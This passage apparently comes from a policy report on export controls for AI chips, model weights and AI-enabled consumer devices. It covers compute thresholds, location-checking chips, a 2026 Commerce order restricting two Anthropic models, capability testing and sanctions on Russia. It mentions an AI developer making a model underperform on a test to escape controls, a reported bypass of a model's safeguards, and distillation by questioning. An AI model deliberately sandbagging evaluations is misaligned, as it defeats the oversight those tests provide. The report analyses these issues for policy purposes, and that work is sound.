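The burden would fall mostly on ordinary trade. BIS expected its 2023 changes, which mainly concerned data-centre chips and the strongest gaming cards, to bring in 3,000 notifications and 200 licence applications a year. Covering phones and laptops would add far more, and BIS would face the same problem that led officials to create the mass-market exemption for encryption. It might reduce the burden by letting companies notify it once per product line, but then it would learn little about the buyers.

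Companies abroad could also switch to non-American suppliers, as several commenters warned BIS in 2023. They can't easily do this for the most advanced chips, because the *foreign direct product rule* extends US controls to some foreign chips made with American technology or equipment. Slower chips are easier to replace. IAPS thought it likely that China's own AI chips would perform about as well as high-end gaming cards, which have more than ten times the headset processor's score. A licence requirement at 300 would therefore restrict exports of chips that Chinese companies can probably make for themselves.

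It would also fit poorly with recent policy. In January 2026 BIS announced in the Federal Register (2026) that it would review licence applications for China case by case, instead of normally refusing them, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP 44 times that of the headset processor. The licences carry conditions. For example, shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. But a government that is prepared to license H200s has little reason to refuse headsets because of their computing power.

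The list already has a lower threshold in entry 3A991.p, which covers chips that do at least 8 trillion operations per second at any bit length. A headset processor sold on its own far exceeds that. The entry's only reason for control is anti-terrorism, and in 2023 BIS also made these chips eligible for its licence exception for consumer communications devices, calling them "low-level items". A performance threshold probably can't usefully do more than this for low-end chips. Investigators have found ordinary chips in recovered weapons, but a threshold low enough to cover those would also cover most consumer electronics.

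### Chips that report their location

Listed chips can also end up somewhere other than their declared destination. One proposal is to have each chip prove roughly where it is. The chip holds a secret key, and a trusted server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures the time t this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ c × t ÷ 2,

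where c is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose an exporter has a licence to send chips to a data centre in Malaysia, and the server is in Singapore. A reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, could not reply in less than 30 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can delay the reply from a chip that is where it should be. The method also requires that nobody can extract the key. A smuggler who copied it could run a small computer in Malaysia that sends back correct replies while the chip is used in China.

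In 2023 BIS asked the industry for ideas on a related safeguard, chips that cannot join a large training cluster, and offered to exempt such products from 3A090 and 4A090. In its example, a set of up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely with each other but could send no more than 1 gigabyte per second in or out. The chips would identify each other by a cryptographic signature, with the key in tamper-proof hardware. At that speed, sharing the 6 gigabytes of corrections from the earlier example would take six seconds per step, so the set could train small and medium models but would work poorly in a cluster training a large one.

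Location reporting has support in Washington but does not appear to be a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on listed chips, and on products that contain them, within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if a chip turned up in the wrong place. The bill does not appear to have become law by December 2026. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended exploring the idea of location checks. For H200 sales to China, BIS chose other safeguards, including laboratory tests before export, checks on the buyer's customers and a list of remote users in embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's summary of the November rule's main changes does not mention location checks.

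Location checks would not have closed the gap that the November rule addresses, since a chip can be in its licensed location while a company in another country uses it over the internet. They would be even less useful for headsets. The bill covers only listed chips, and a headset's owner can lawfully carry it through several countries in a week. A headset that runs its models on the device also doesn't need to be online, so a user could hide its location by keeping it disconnected.

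## Can controls attach to the AI model instead of the device?

Limits on chip speed miss headsets and radios because small models need little computing. Since the sensitive ability is in the model, a government could require a licence for the model itself, whatever device it runs on. The United States has tried this twice. In January 2025 BIS put the weights of the largest models on its control list, but it never enforced the entry. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, then withdrew the order after 18 days.

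### Listing the weights

The list entry, 4E091, was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule about chips and data centres. It covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Later training, such as fine-tuning a finished model for a particular job, counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country, and BIS planned to refuse most applications except those for 18 friendly destinations, including Canada, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in those destinations could also have received weights without a licence in most countries if they took specified security measures.

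BIS chose the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Developers often publish a model's architecture, or others can work it out, but training new weights for a leading model takes thousands of listed chips and several months. The safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with weapons are also easier to remove for someone who has the weights than for someone who can only use the chatbot. Weights are easy to copy, too, and BIS feared that a terrorist group that obtained them once might have the model's full abilities permanently.

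BIS meant to set the threshold just above the models already in circulation. Companies had stored the weights of smaller models all over the world, and foreign developers offered similar ones, so BIS thought controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts expected models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to make dangerous activities significantly easier. Ten thousand Nvidia H200 chips running at full speed would take nearly four months to do that many operations.

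Open-weight models were exempt, however much computing had gone into them. BIS knew of none above the threshold, and judged that for the time being the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. One example it gave was translation, where small companies had built many of the best applications on open-weight models. A company could also retrain an open-weight model without bringing it under the entry if the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. Closed models less capable than the best open-weight model were also exempt, because nobody would have a reason to steal them.

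BIS also did not restrict customers' access to models over the internet. A company in Brazil could have kept using an American model through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The licence requirement depended on where the weights were stored, and with an API they stay on the developer's servers.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the whole rule, and it did not enforce the rule in the meantime. Entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally repealed the rule along with its new limits on renting chips. So there is no record of how the entry would have worked in practice.

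### An embedded model against the threshold

BIS showed how to count operations with a small example. A model with a single layer that connects I inputs to O outputs has N = I × O weights. Running one piece of training data through it takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Working out how to correct the weights takes about 4N more. With D pieces of data, the total is

operations = 6 × N × D.

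Engineers use the same formula as a rough estimate for language models, where D is the number of *tokens* (words and word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³ operations.

| Model | Training operations | How far below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical signal classifier for a radio | 3 × 10¹⁶ | about 3 billion times |
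| Hypothetical phone model, 3 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²³ | about 560 times |
| DeepSeek's V3, 37 billion parameters in use per token, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 30 times |
| Hypothetical model with 1.7 trillion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 10²⁶ | at the threshold |

The weights of the model in the last row would fill more than 800 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, far too much for a headset. The 3-billion-parameter model could reach the threshold only if its developer trained it on over 500 times as much text. Entry 4E091 would therefore have left out almost every model that fits in a portable device, including those that recognise faces, voices or radio signals.

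Lowering the threshold would not help. A single gaming card can train the signal classifier in minutes, so a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover the coursework of most students in machine learning classes.

### What training compute misses

Training compute worked fairly well as a measure of capability while developers improved their models mainly by making them bigger. BIS relied on research showing that, for a fixed architecture, more training compute goes with better performance. Developers have since found ways to improve a model that use less training compute.

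DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, a week after 4E091 took effect. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built it from V3, which is at about a thirtieth of the threshold by the formula above, and the additional training took a fraction of the computing V3 needed. Later that year, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computing to train GPT-5 than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

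Models like R1 gain much of their ability at run time, by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each token takes about 2N operations, so a 200-token answer from the 3-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 × 10¹² operations, and an answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes 100 times as many. The longer answer may be much better, but it comes from the same weights, with the same number of training operations that BIS would have counted. On a headset, unlike on a server, the battery and the owner's patience limit how long a model can reason.

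Distillation weakens the measure further, because it can make a model much better at hard science questions, as described earlier, without making it bigger. By the same formula, distilling a model with 33 billion parameters by training it on 10 billion tokens of a larger model's answers takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations, one 50,000th of the threshold.

BIS addressed this problem in a note. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the exporter had to add the operations that produced the data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add all the operations used to train it. Even a headset model could therefore have come under 4E091. A maker who trained a 3-billion-parameter model largely on the outputs of a closed model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train would have had to count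 those operations too.

But the note would probably have missed the most common kind of distillation. If a developer takes a model already trained on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text and trains it further on 10 billion tokens of a larger model's answers, the answers make up only about 0.1% of the training. That is far below 10%, so the larger model's operations would not count. The note also left out the training operations of open-weight models, so a developer could distill one without counting them.

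The note would have been hard to enforce abroad as well. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities by systematically questioning them. The weights of a model distilled this way might never pass through the United States. BIS extended 4E091 to foreign weights only if their developer had trained them on listed chips or computers, and a model small enough for a headset can be trained without them.

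Even so, training compute has practical advantages as a legal threshold. Developers can calculate it from records they already keep, and BIS pointed out that they set a budget of operations before training starts. A company can therefore tell whether it will need a licence before it spends the money, which would be impossible if the rule relied on testing the finished model. The threshold also spares small firms and universities, since few organisations can afford 10²⁶ operations. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" and promised to consider better measures as they became available.

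These advantages make training compute useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look. A rule based on compute alone, however, would miss dangerous models trained with little compute and control models that needed a lot of it but aren't dangerous. Compute doesn't work even as a first filter for models in ordinary products, because none of them comes near the threshold.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

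Anthropic makes the Claude family of AI models. In June 2026 its newest were Fable 5, which hundreds of millions of people could use, and Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received an *"is informed" letter* from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Such a letter tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named item or transaction. It is private and takes effect at once, without a draft rule or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but that the scope of this one was unprecedented.

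Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model anywhere in the world, and this included its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reported on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, lost access while it was evaluating them.

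The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "trusted partners", mainly organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained fully restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he wrote to Anthropic that neither model needed a licence any longer, even for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

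The order differed from 4E091 on almost every point:

| | Entry 4E091 | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Two named models from one company |
| Use over the internet | No licence needed | Licence needed for every foreign user |
| Foreign staff in the United States | Exempt at American companies and those from friendly countries | Licence needed until 26 June for Mythos 5 and until 30 June for Fable 5 |
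| Test for coverage | Training operations | None published |
| Public notice | Published rule with a period for comment | Private letter |
| Time in force | Never enforced | 18 days |

In 2025, BIS deliberately left customers free to use the largest models over the internet, but the Commerce Department restricted that access a year later.

### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick cited two legal authorities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave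 BIS some factual basis for concern about those services, but the firm knew of no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person in every country because of that concern.

Both authorities apply to exports, so the order also depends on whether Anthropic exports anything when a model answers a foreign user's question. There is a strong case that it does not, because the user sends a prompt and gets back text without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, a deemed export requires a "release", and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Companies have also relied on BIS's older opinions about cloud computing to treat remote use of software as outside the rules.

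In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring foreign remote access to controlled American technology under export law. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power. BIS also did not claim the power in its November 2026 rule on rented computing, which requires licences for the chips but not for remote access to them.

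The government could reply that access amounts to release because a foreign laboratory can distil a model by asking it enough questions. The Harvard essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model count as release. This argument seems right under the present rules. The comparison is weaker as a guide to policy, because distillation is cheap and works well, while reconstructed source code is usually poor.

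Under a different theory, the export is the model's answers. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, that American law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack could meet that definition, and the user clearly receives them. The control list also has a suitable entry, for technology to develop intrusion software. But this theory would support a licence requirement only for certain answers. Lutnick's letter covered the two models as a whole and did not name any listed item that their answers would help to make. Rozenshtein concludes that the government could justify a ban on all foreign use only by showing that Anthropic's filters were not good enough to block the dangerous answers.

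The weights are a much easier case. Rozenshtein regards them as the actual technology, so giving them to a foreign engineer at Anthropic would probably be a release. A control limited to the weights would not have affected customers, only the company's foreign staff, possibly including the researchers who would have to fix the problem.

### The case for the order

The government's public explanation came mostly from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. As Rozenshtein recounts it, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards. Sacks called the result the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The order was the quickest way to act, because a new rule would have taken months to write. If the danger was as serious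 as Sacks said, anyone with an account could have exploited the weakness in the meantime.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the facts. It described the technique as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. It said the technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any trick. Anthropic also thought that no company could make a model completely resistant to such techniques, so it tried to make them narrow or expensive and kept customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks. It argued that no company could release a new model under the government's standard.

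Outsiders could not settle this dispute, because neither side published the demonstration. But even if Sacks was right, the order was poorly suited to the danger. A weakness in the safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, yet the order's terms allowed Americans to keep using the model. They lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. An analysis published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interpreted the order as a safety measure that used the wrong legal tool, singling out foreign nationals because export control was the only one available. That seems the most convincing explanation of the order's odd scope.

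The order did give the government leverage. According to DW, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security problems and address them on its own initiative. Anthropic might have agreed to that without a shutdown, since it had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government for weeks before the release. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Rozenshtein likewise argued that Congress should set the standards if the government is going to switch models on and off.

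Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute. It also invoked a rule in the sanctions laws that protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from trade bans. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

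Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which left the court with little to cancel. No court appears to have ruled on the order by December 2026, so whether the Commerce Department can treat access to a model as an export remains unsettled. The government also changed its encryption rules in the 1990s before the courts had finished deciding the challenges to them.

### Weights that have already been sold

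Anthropic could obey the June order within hours because both models ran on servers it controlled. A company that sells a model inside a headset cannot cut off access that way.

Suppose an American company has sold 100,000 headsets in 40 countries, each of which stores a voice-separation model on the device. BIS then learns that the model can pick out a conversation 30 metres away and sends the company a letter requiring a licence for the model. The company would have to stop shipping new headsets abroad, because each one contains a copy of the weights. It would also need a licence to send updates with new versions of the model. The 100,000 headsets already sold would keep working.

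The company might want to send an update that removes the model, as Meta removed the face recognition code from its app. Owners who never connect their headsets would not receive the update, and others could decline it. The update would also be an export of software, so a broadly worded letter might require a licence to send it. BIS could avoid that by exempting updates that only remove or limit a function. The June order had a similar flaw, because until 30 June it barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from Fable 5, the model the government wanted fixed.

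A list entry like 4E091 could do no more about the headsets already sold, because it applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers the weights. In principle, that includes an owner in Spain selling a used headset to a neighbour, since American rules also cover transfers within a foreign country. No government could police such sales. Once an owner extracts the weights and passes them to others, neither tool can recover them.

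BIS assumed in 2025 that developers kept their best closed weights to themselves. That is reasonable for a model on a server, and it explains why BIS could control the weights without controlling API access. When the model is built into a product, the customer gets both the weights and the use of the model. Encrypting the weights makes them harder to copy, and probably means that a shop in New York does not "release" them by selling a headset to a tourist. But the tourist can still take the headset home and use all of the model's capabilities.

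Controls on weights would therefore have to apply before the first sale, while the maker still decides who gets a copy. By then the maker also has a finished model that somebody can test.

### Testing what a model can do

A government could control models by their test scores instead of the number of operations used to train them. BIS came close to this in 4E091, which exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. To judge whether a model qualified, an exporter could rely on guidance from BIS or on opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, based on widely used benchmarks. The exemption would have covered more models as open-weight models improved. But BIS converted the result of this comparison back into a number of operations to give companies a fixed figure.

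Capability tests could also support a new list entry. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical parameters that concern it and publish them in the temporary series that once contained the control on geospatial software. Companies would then know in advance which models need a licence, unlike in June 2026.

The Fable dispute shows how much a test would have to specify, starting with whether the model is tested with its safeguards or without them. Customers who use a model over the internet face the safeguards, while someone who has the weights can remove them. A test for access controls should therefore measure what users can get the model to do despite the safeguards, and a test for weight controls should measure what the model can do without any. A single score would mislead in one of the two cases. Anthropic also distinguished between narrow techniques for bypassing safeguards,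 which work on some requests, and universal ones, which open up nearly everything. No tester had found a universal one for Fable.

Scores also depend on chance and effort. Suppose an entry covers models that solve at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. A model that solves 45% on average would still reach 50 nearly one time in five, by luck. With 1,000 tasks and a threshold of 500, that would happen less than once in a thousand tests, but somebody would have to write 1,000 good tasks and keep them secret so that developers could not train on them. The number of attempts matters even more. If a model solves a task 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in 20 attempts is

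1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

An attacker can run a hacking program to see whether it works, so 19 failures don't matter if the next attempt succeeds. The entry would have to specify the number of attempts, the model's tools and how long it may reason. Even then, the score would only be a minimum, because someone with better tools or more computing power could get better results from the same weights. A developer that wanted to avoid the control would also have a reason to make its model do badly on the test.

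These problems are smaller for the models in headsets and radios because they do only one or two things. A laboratory could play a set of recordings to a signal classifier, at a stated noise level, and count how many it labels correctly. The same approach would work for a voice separator, with loudspeakers at measured distances. The radio entry 5A001.b.5 already includes instructions for measuring how fast a receiver changes channel, and BIS could write similar instructions for measuring how well a receiver identifies signals. The maker could run the test before the first sale, as it now does for switching time, and repeat it before each update.

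Tests of specific functions would also avoid the main fault of using training compute as the measure, since a well-made classifier scores well even if it took little computing to train. For radios, the test recordings would be hard to choose. A public test would have to use signals that governments are willing to publish, which are mostly civilian, and the result for a classifier trained on civilian signals could show little about how well it recognises military ones. The agencies with the best recordings of foreign military radios have good reasons not to share them with exporters.

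## Can controls on the user and the use cover what the lists miss?

Governments do not have to define or test a learned function if they control the customer instead. Catch-all controls do this for unlisted products, whichever model they run, but the exporter then has to find out enough about the customer to know whether the rule applies.

### Customers that need an American licence

The main American rule on military customers covers seven countries, according to BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. For Russia and Belarus, an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it knows the item is for a military use or user. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, the rule covers only items with certain codes. The Vision Pro has one of those codes, 5A992, but this part of the rule does not cover EAR99 goods such as AirPods. BIS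 normally refuses these licences.

The term *military end user* includes the armed forces, the national police, most government intelligence organisations, and anyone whose work is intended to support military uses. Those uses include building the product into a weapon and helping to operate, repair or develop one, so a private workshop that services tanks would count.

Under the EAR, an exporter "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look, so an exporter can't protect itself by asking no questions.

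BIS helps by naming some customers in its *Entity List*, which contains foreign companies and organisations that the government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send many of them even EAR99 goods. A committee of officials from several departments decides on additions. In September 2025 BIS extended its lists to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but suspended the change that November. The suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Until then, exporters can often sell to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company without a licence.

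A separate rule, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, if the exporter knows it is for military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. BIS can also write to a single company, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic. The November 2026 rule on rented computing, which Morrison Foerster summarised, is an end-use control on data centres.

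### What EU law requires

Under Articles 4 and 5 of the EU dual-use regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if an authority has told the exporter that the item may be intended for one of the uses of concern. An exporter that is itself aware of such a use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

Article 4 deals with weapons, and its military test is narrower than the American one. It applies only if the buyer's country or the destination is under an arms embargo. The customer must also intend to build the item into listed military equipment, use it to produce, test or maintain such equipment, or use it as an unfinished product in an arms factory. If an army under an arms embargo buys headsets and only wears them, it does not clearly do any of these, but Article 4 applies if it builds them into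 a tank's intercom.

Article 5 deals with *cyber-surveillance items*, which are items specially designed for secretly watching people by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. The uses of concern are internal repression and serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explain that an item must have been designed mainly for covert surveillance, though it may have other uses. Face recognition software that can analyse stored video might qualify. Cameras that film public spaces do not, because they do not take data from an information or telecommunication system, but a system that combines such cameras with AI might.

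Being "aware" means having positive knowledge, so the possibility of misuse is not enough, but the exporter must still take steps to find out. The guidelines list warning signs, such as advertising that mentions covert surveillance, reports of misuse of a similar product, or a customer with obvious ties to a government with a record of repression.

Member states may lower this bar to "grounds for suspecting". Fifteen have done so for Article 4 and nine for Article 5, plus two regions of Belgium in each case, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026). Germany, France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands have not lowered it for either article. An exporter's well-founded suspicion is therefore enough to require a licence in Sweden but may not be in Germany.

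### Three sales

Suppose an American company offers China's police ministry a headset that can pick strangers' voices out of a crowd. If the headset falls under 5A992 because of its encryption, the company needs a licence and will probably not get one. If its only encryption protects a Bluetooth link, the headset is probably EAR99, and the American military rule does not cover it. The outcome under that rule therefore depends on the headset's encryption, which has nothing to do with its ability to pick out voices. The company could still need a licence if the ministry is on the Entity List or the headset counts as a secret interception device under 5A980. The handheld radio needs a licence anyway, because its signal classifier puts it in 5A001. The military rule does not apply to police ministries outside the seven countries.

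A European company would probably need no licence for the headset either. Police officers wearing it would probably not count as a use covered by Article 4. Article 5 probably doesn't cover its microphones, because they pick up sound from the air and not data from a telecommunication system, and the guidelines exclude cameras for the same reason. Software that separated voices on intercepted phone calls would fit Article 5 much better. The radio identifies transmitters, and the guidelines exclude the surveillance of "objects, sites or machines". The company's government could still require a licence under Article 9, which lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights.

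Sales to institutions give regulators one advantage, because the customer usually wants support. If the maker learns a year later that an army is building the headsets into its vehicles, it must apply the rules again, using what it now knows, before sending the next software update.

A maker that sells through a distributor knows the distributor but not the distributor's customers. BIS has published best practices for the goods Russia wants most, including a sample form on which buyers certify how they will use the goods, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's article *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted*. The EU guidelines also advise exporters to check distributors and resellers and to ask for end-use statements. Such a form creates evidence against a buyer who lies, but it can't show where 2,000 headsets went after leaving the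 warehouse. An order far larger than the local market could absorb would be a reason to ask more questions.

Exporters who sell online have almost no information to assess. The shop has a name, an address and a payment, and its software can compare the name with government lists. If someone orders one headset to a flat in Istanbul, the seller can't tell from the order how it will be used. Customs officers see one small parcel among very many, with a short description, and the buyer can pass the headset on to anybody. In most such sales, the seller has broken no rule even if the headset ends up with an army.

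### Fifty customs codes

The largest test of controls on ordinary electronics began when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan drew up a shared list of 50 kinds of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) identifies each by the six-digit customs code that traders already declare, rather than by technical thresholds.

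| Tier | Number of codes | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits, including processors and memory |
| 2 | 5 | Communications equipment, radio navigation aids, capacitors |
| 3.A | 16 | Other electronics, such as transistors, antennas and digital cameras |
| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, aircraft parts, optical and navigation instruments |
| 4.A | 11 | Equipment for making and testing electronics |
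| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts |

The codes cover EAR99 goods as well as items on the control list. They serve mainly as a warning to companies and banks about which goods are likely to be diverted. The bans are in separate sanctions and export rules.

Customs codes avoid much of the classification trouble described in earlier sections. Code 8517.62 covers machines that receive, convert and transmit voice, images or other data. A wireless headset fits that description whichever model runs inside it, even if the maker later replaces the model. The code is very broad and also covers network switches. That breadth is workable for a country that the allies have largely stopped supplying with advanced technology, but requiring a licence for every headset going to China or India would cause far more disruption. The handheld radio would probably fall under a different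 code, 8525.60, which is not among the 50. A file of model weights sent over the internet has no customs code.

### What happened to trade and prices

Russia no longer publishes detailed trade statistics, so researchers rely on what its trading partners report. The second quarterly edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that the value of Russia's imports of high-priority goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period, even though its arms industry was expanding and needed more of them. Direct sales from the countries that imposed the controls almost disappeared, while China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%.

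Replacement was uneven. Chinese suppliers took over nearly all the trade in static converters, a kind of power supply. Hong Kong took over the trade in processors, which could mean that Western chips were still reaching Russia indirectly. Russia increased its imports in only one tier, machine tools.

The first edition of the study, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), traced some of the other routes. Russia's purchases of tier 3.A goods from India rose from at most about $10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks in July about handling payments for such goods, and by September purchases had fallen to $7 million. Imports of tier 3.B goods from Malaysia also peaked in August 2024, at $20 million, then fell to under $1 million a month for most of 2025.

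The true flows are larger than these figures show, because the United Arab Emirates reports no product-level data and several other countries report late. *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026), an announcement from the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), which produces the study, reported in October that a check against individual import transactions also suggested larger flows. CEPII (2025), a French economics institute, judged sanctions less effective in general, finding that suppliers in other countries took over and that Russia could still get the targeted goods.

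Prices rose as well. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a Bank of Finland study, compares what countries charged Russia with what they charged others. Between 2021 and 2024, Chinese prices for controlled goods rose by 87% for Russia, against 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). Some of the apparent growth in trade came only from higher prices. For example, the value of Russia's ball bearing imports from China rose by 76% while the volume fell by 13%, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, so the price per unit roughly doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.0).

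Risinger and Hilgenstock measure the premium Russia paid against two benchmarks. By 2025 Russia paid China about 300% more than China's other customers did, but its premium over the world price had stayed below 50% for most of the war. If a Chinese part costs other buyers $10, similar parts average $30 worldwide and Russia pays $40, the premium is 300% by the first measure and 33% by the second. Russia also bought some goods from other suppliers at or below the world price. Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim that the controls caused the premium, and Russia already paid China extra in 2021.

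For headsets, the Tier 2 premium is more relevant than the average because that tier includes code 8517.62. Tier 2 had one of the smallest Chinese premiums, and other suppliers sold these goods to Russia at a discount to the world price. Ordinary consumer goods also reach Russia through resale without the brand owner's consent, which the Russian government permits. These imports were worth $20.9 billion from January to November 2025, 45% less than a year earlier, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Officials and analysts attributed the fall to tighter government controls and disruption at the border, so it is poor evidence that Western export rules worked.

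### Chips in the wreckage

Trade statistics don't show what happens to goods inside Russia, but investigators can take apart the weapons that Russia fires. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems and counted at least 450 kinds of foreign component. American export controls covered only about 80 of them. Most of the rest were ordinary commercial parts, which control lists leave out on purpose.

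In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the V2U, a Russian strike drone that uses AI to find targets, contained a small Chinese-made computer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. The module is far too slow to count as a listed AI chip, but American rules still forbid its sale to Russia without a licence because of the destination and the user.

Reports from 2026 show no end to the supply:

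- Ukrainian intelligence listed 37 foreign parts in Kometa, a Russian satellite navigation system that resists jamming, and 28 were American, according to Militarnyi's *28 out of 37 Parts Made in USA* (2026).
- Dozens of American and European components were still going into Russian ballistic missiles, as reported by Livingstone (2026), in *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles*.
- A Geran-4 drone shot down near Kyiv contained American chips dated March 2026, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026).

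The date on those chips is the most informative detail because it rules out prewar stocks. The chips went from the factory to a finished weapon in less than nine months. Dates and serial numbers also give investigators a starting point. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026) reports that Ukraine records them for every part it recovers from jet-powered Shahed drones.

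Some weapons depend less on Western parts than others. In the opinion article *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology*, Shumlianskyi (2026) reports that by May 2026 Chinese components made up 65% of the foreign electronics in the Geran-2, an older drone that had relied heavily on Western ones. Shumlianskyi argues that Russia switched partly because getting Western parts by indirect routes had become expensive and complicated.

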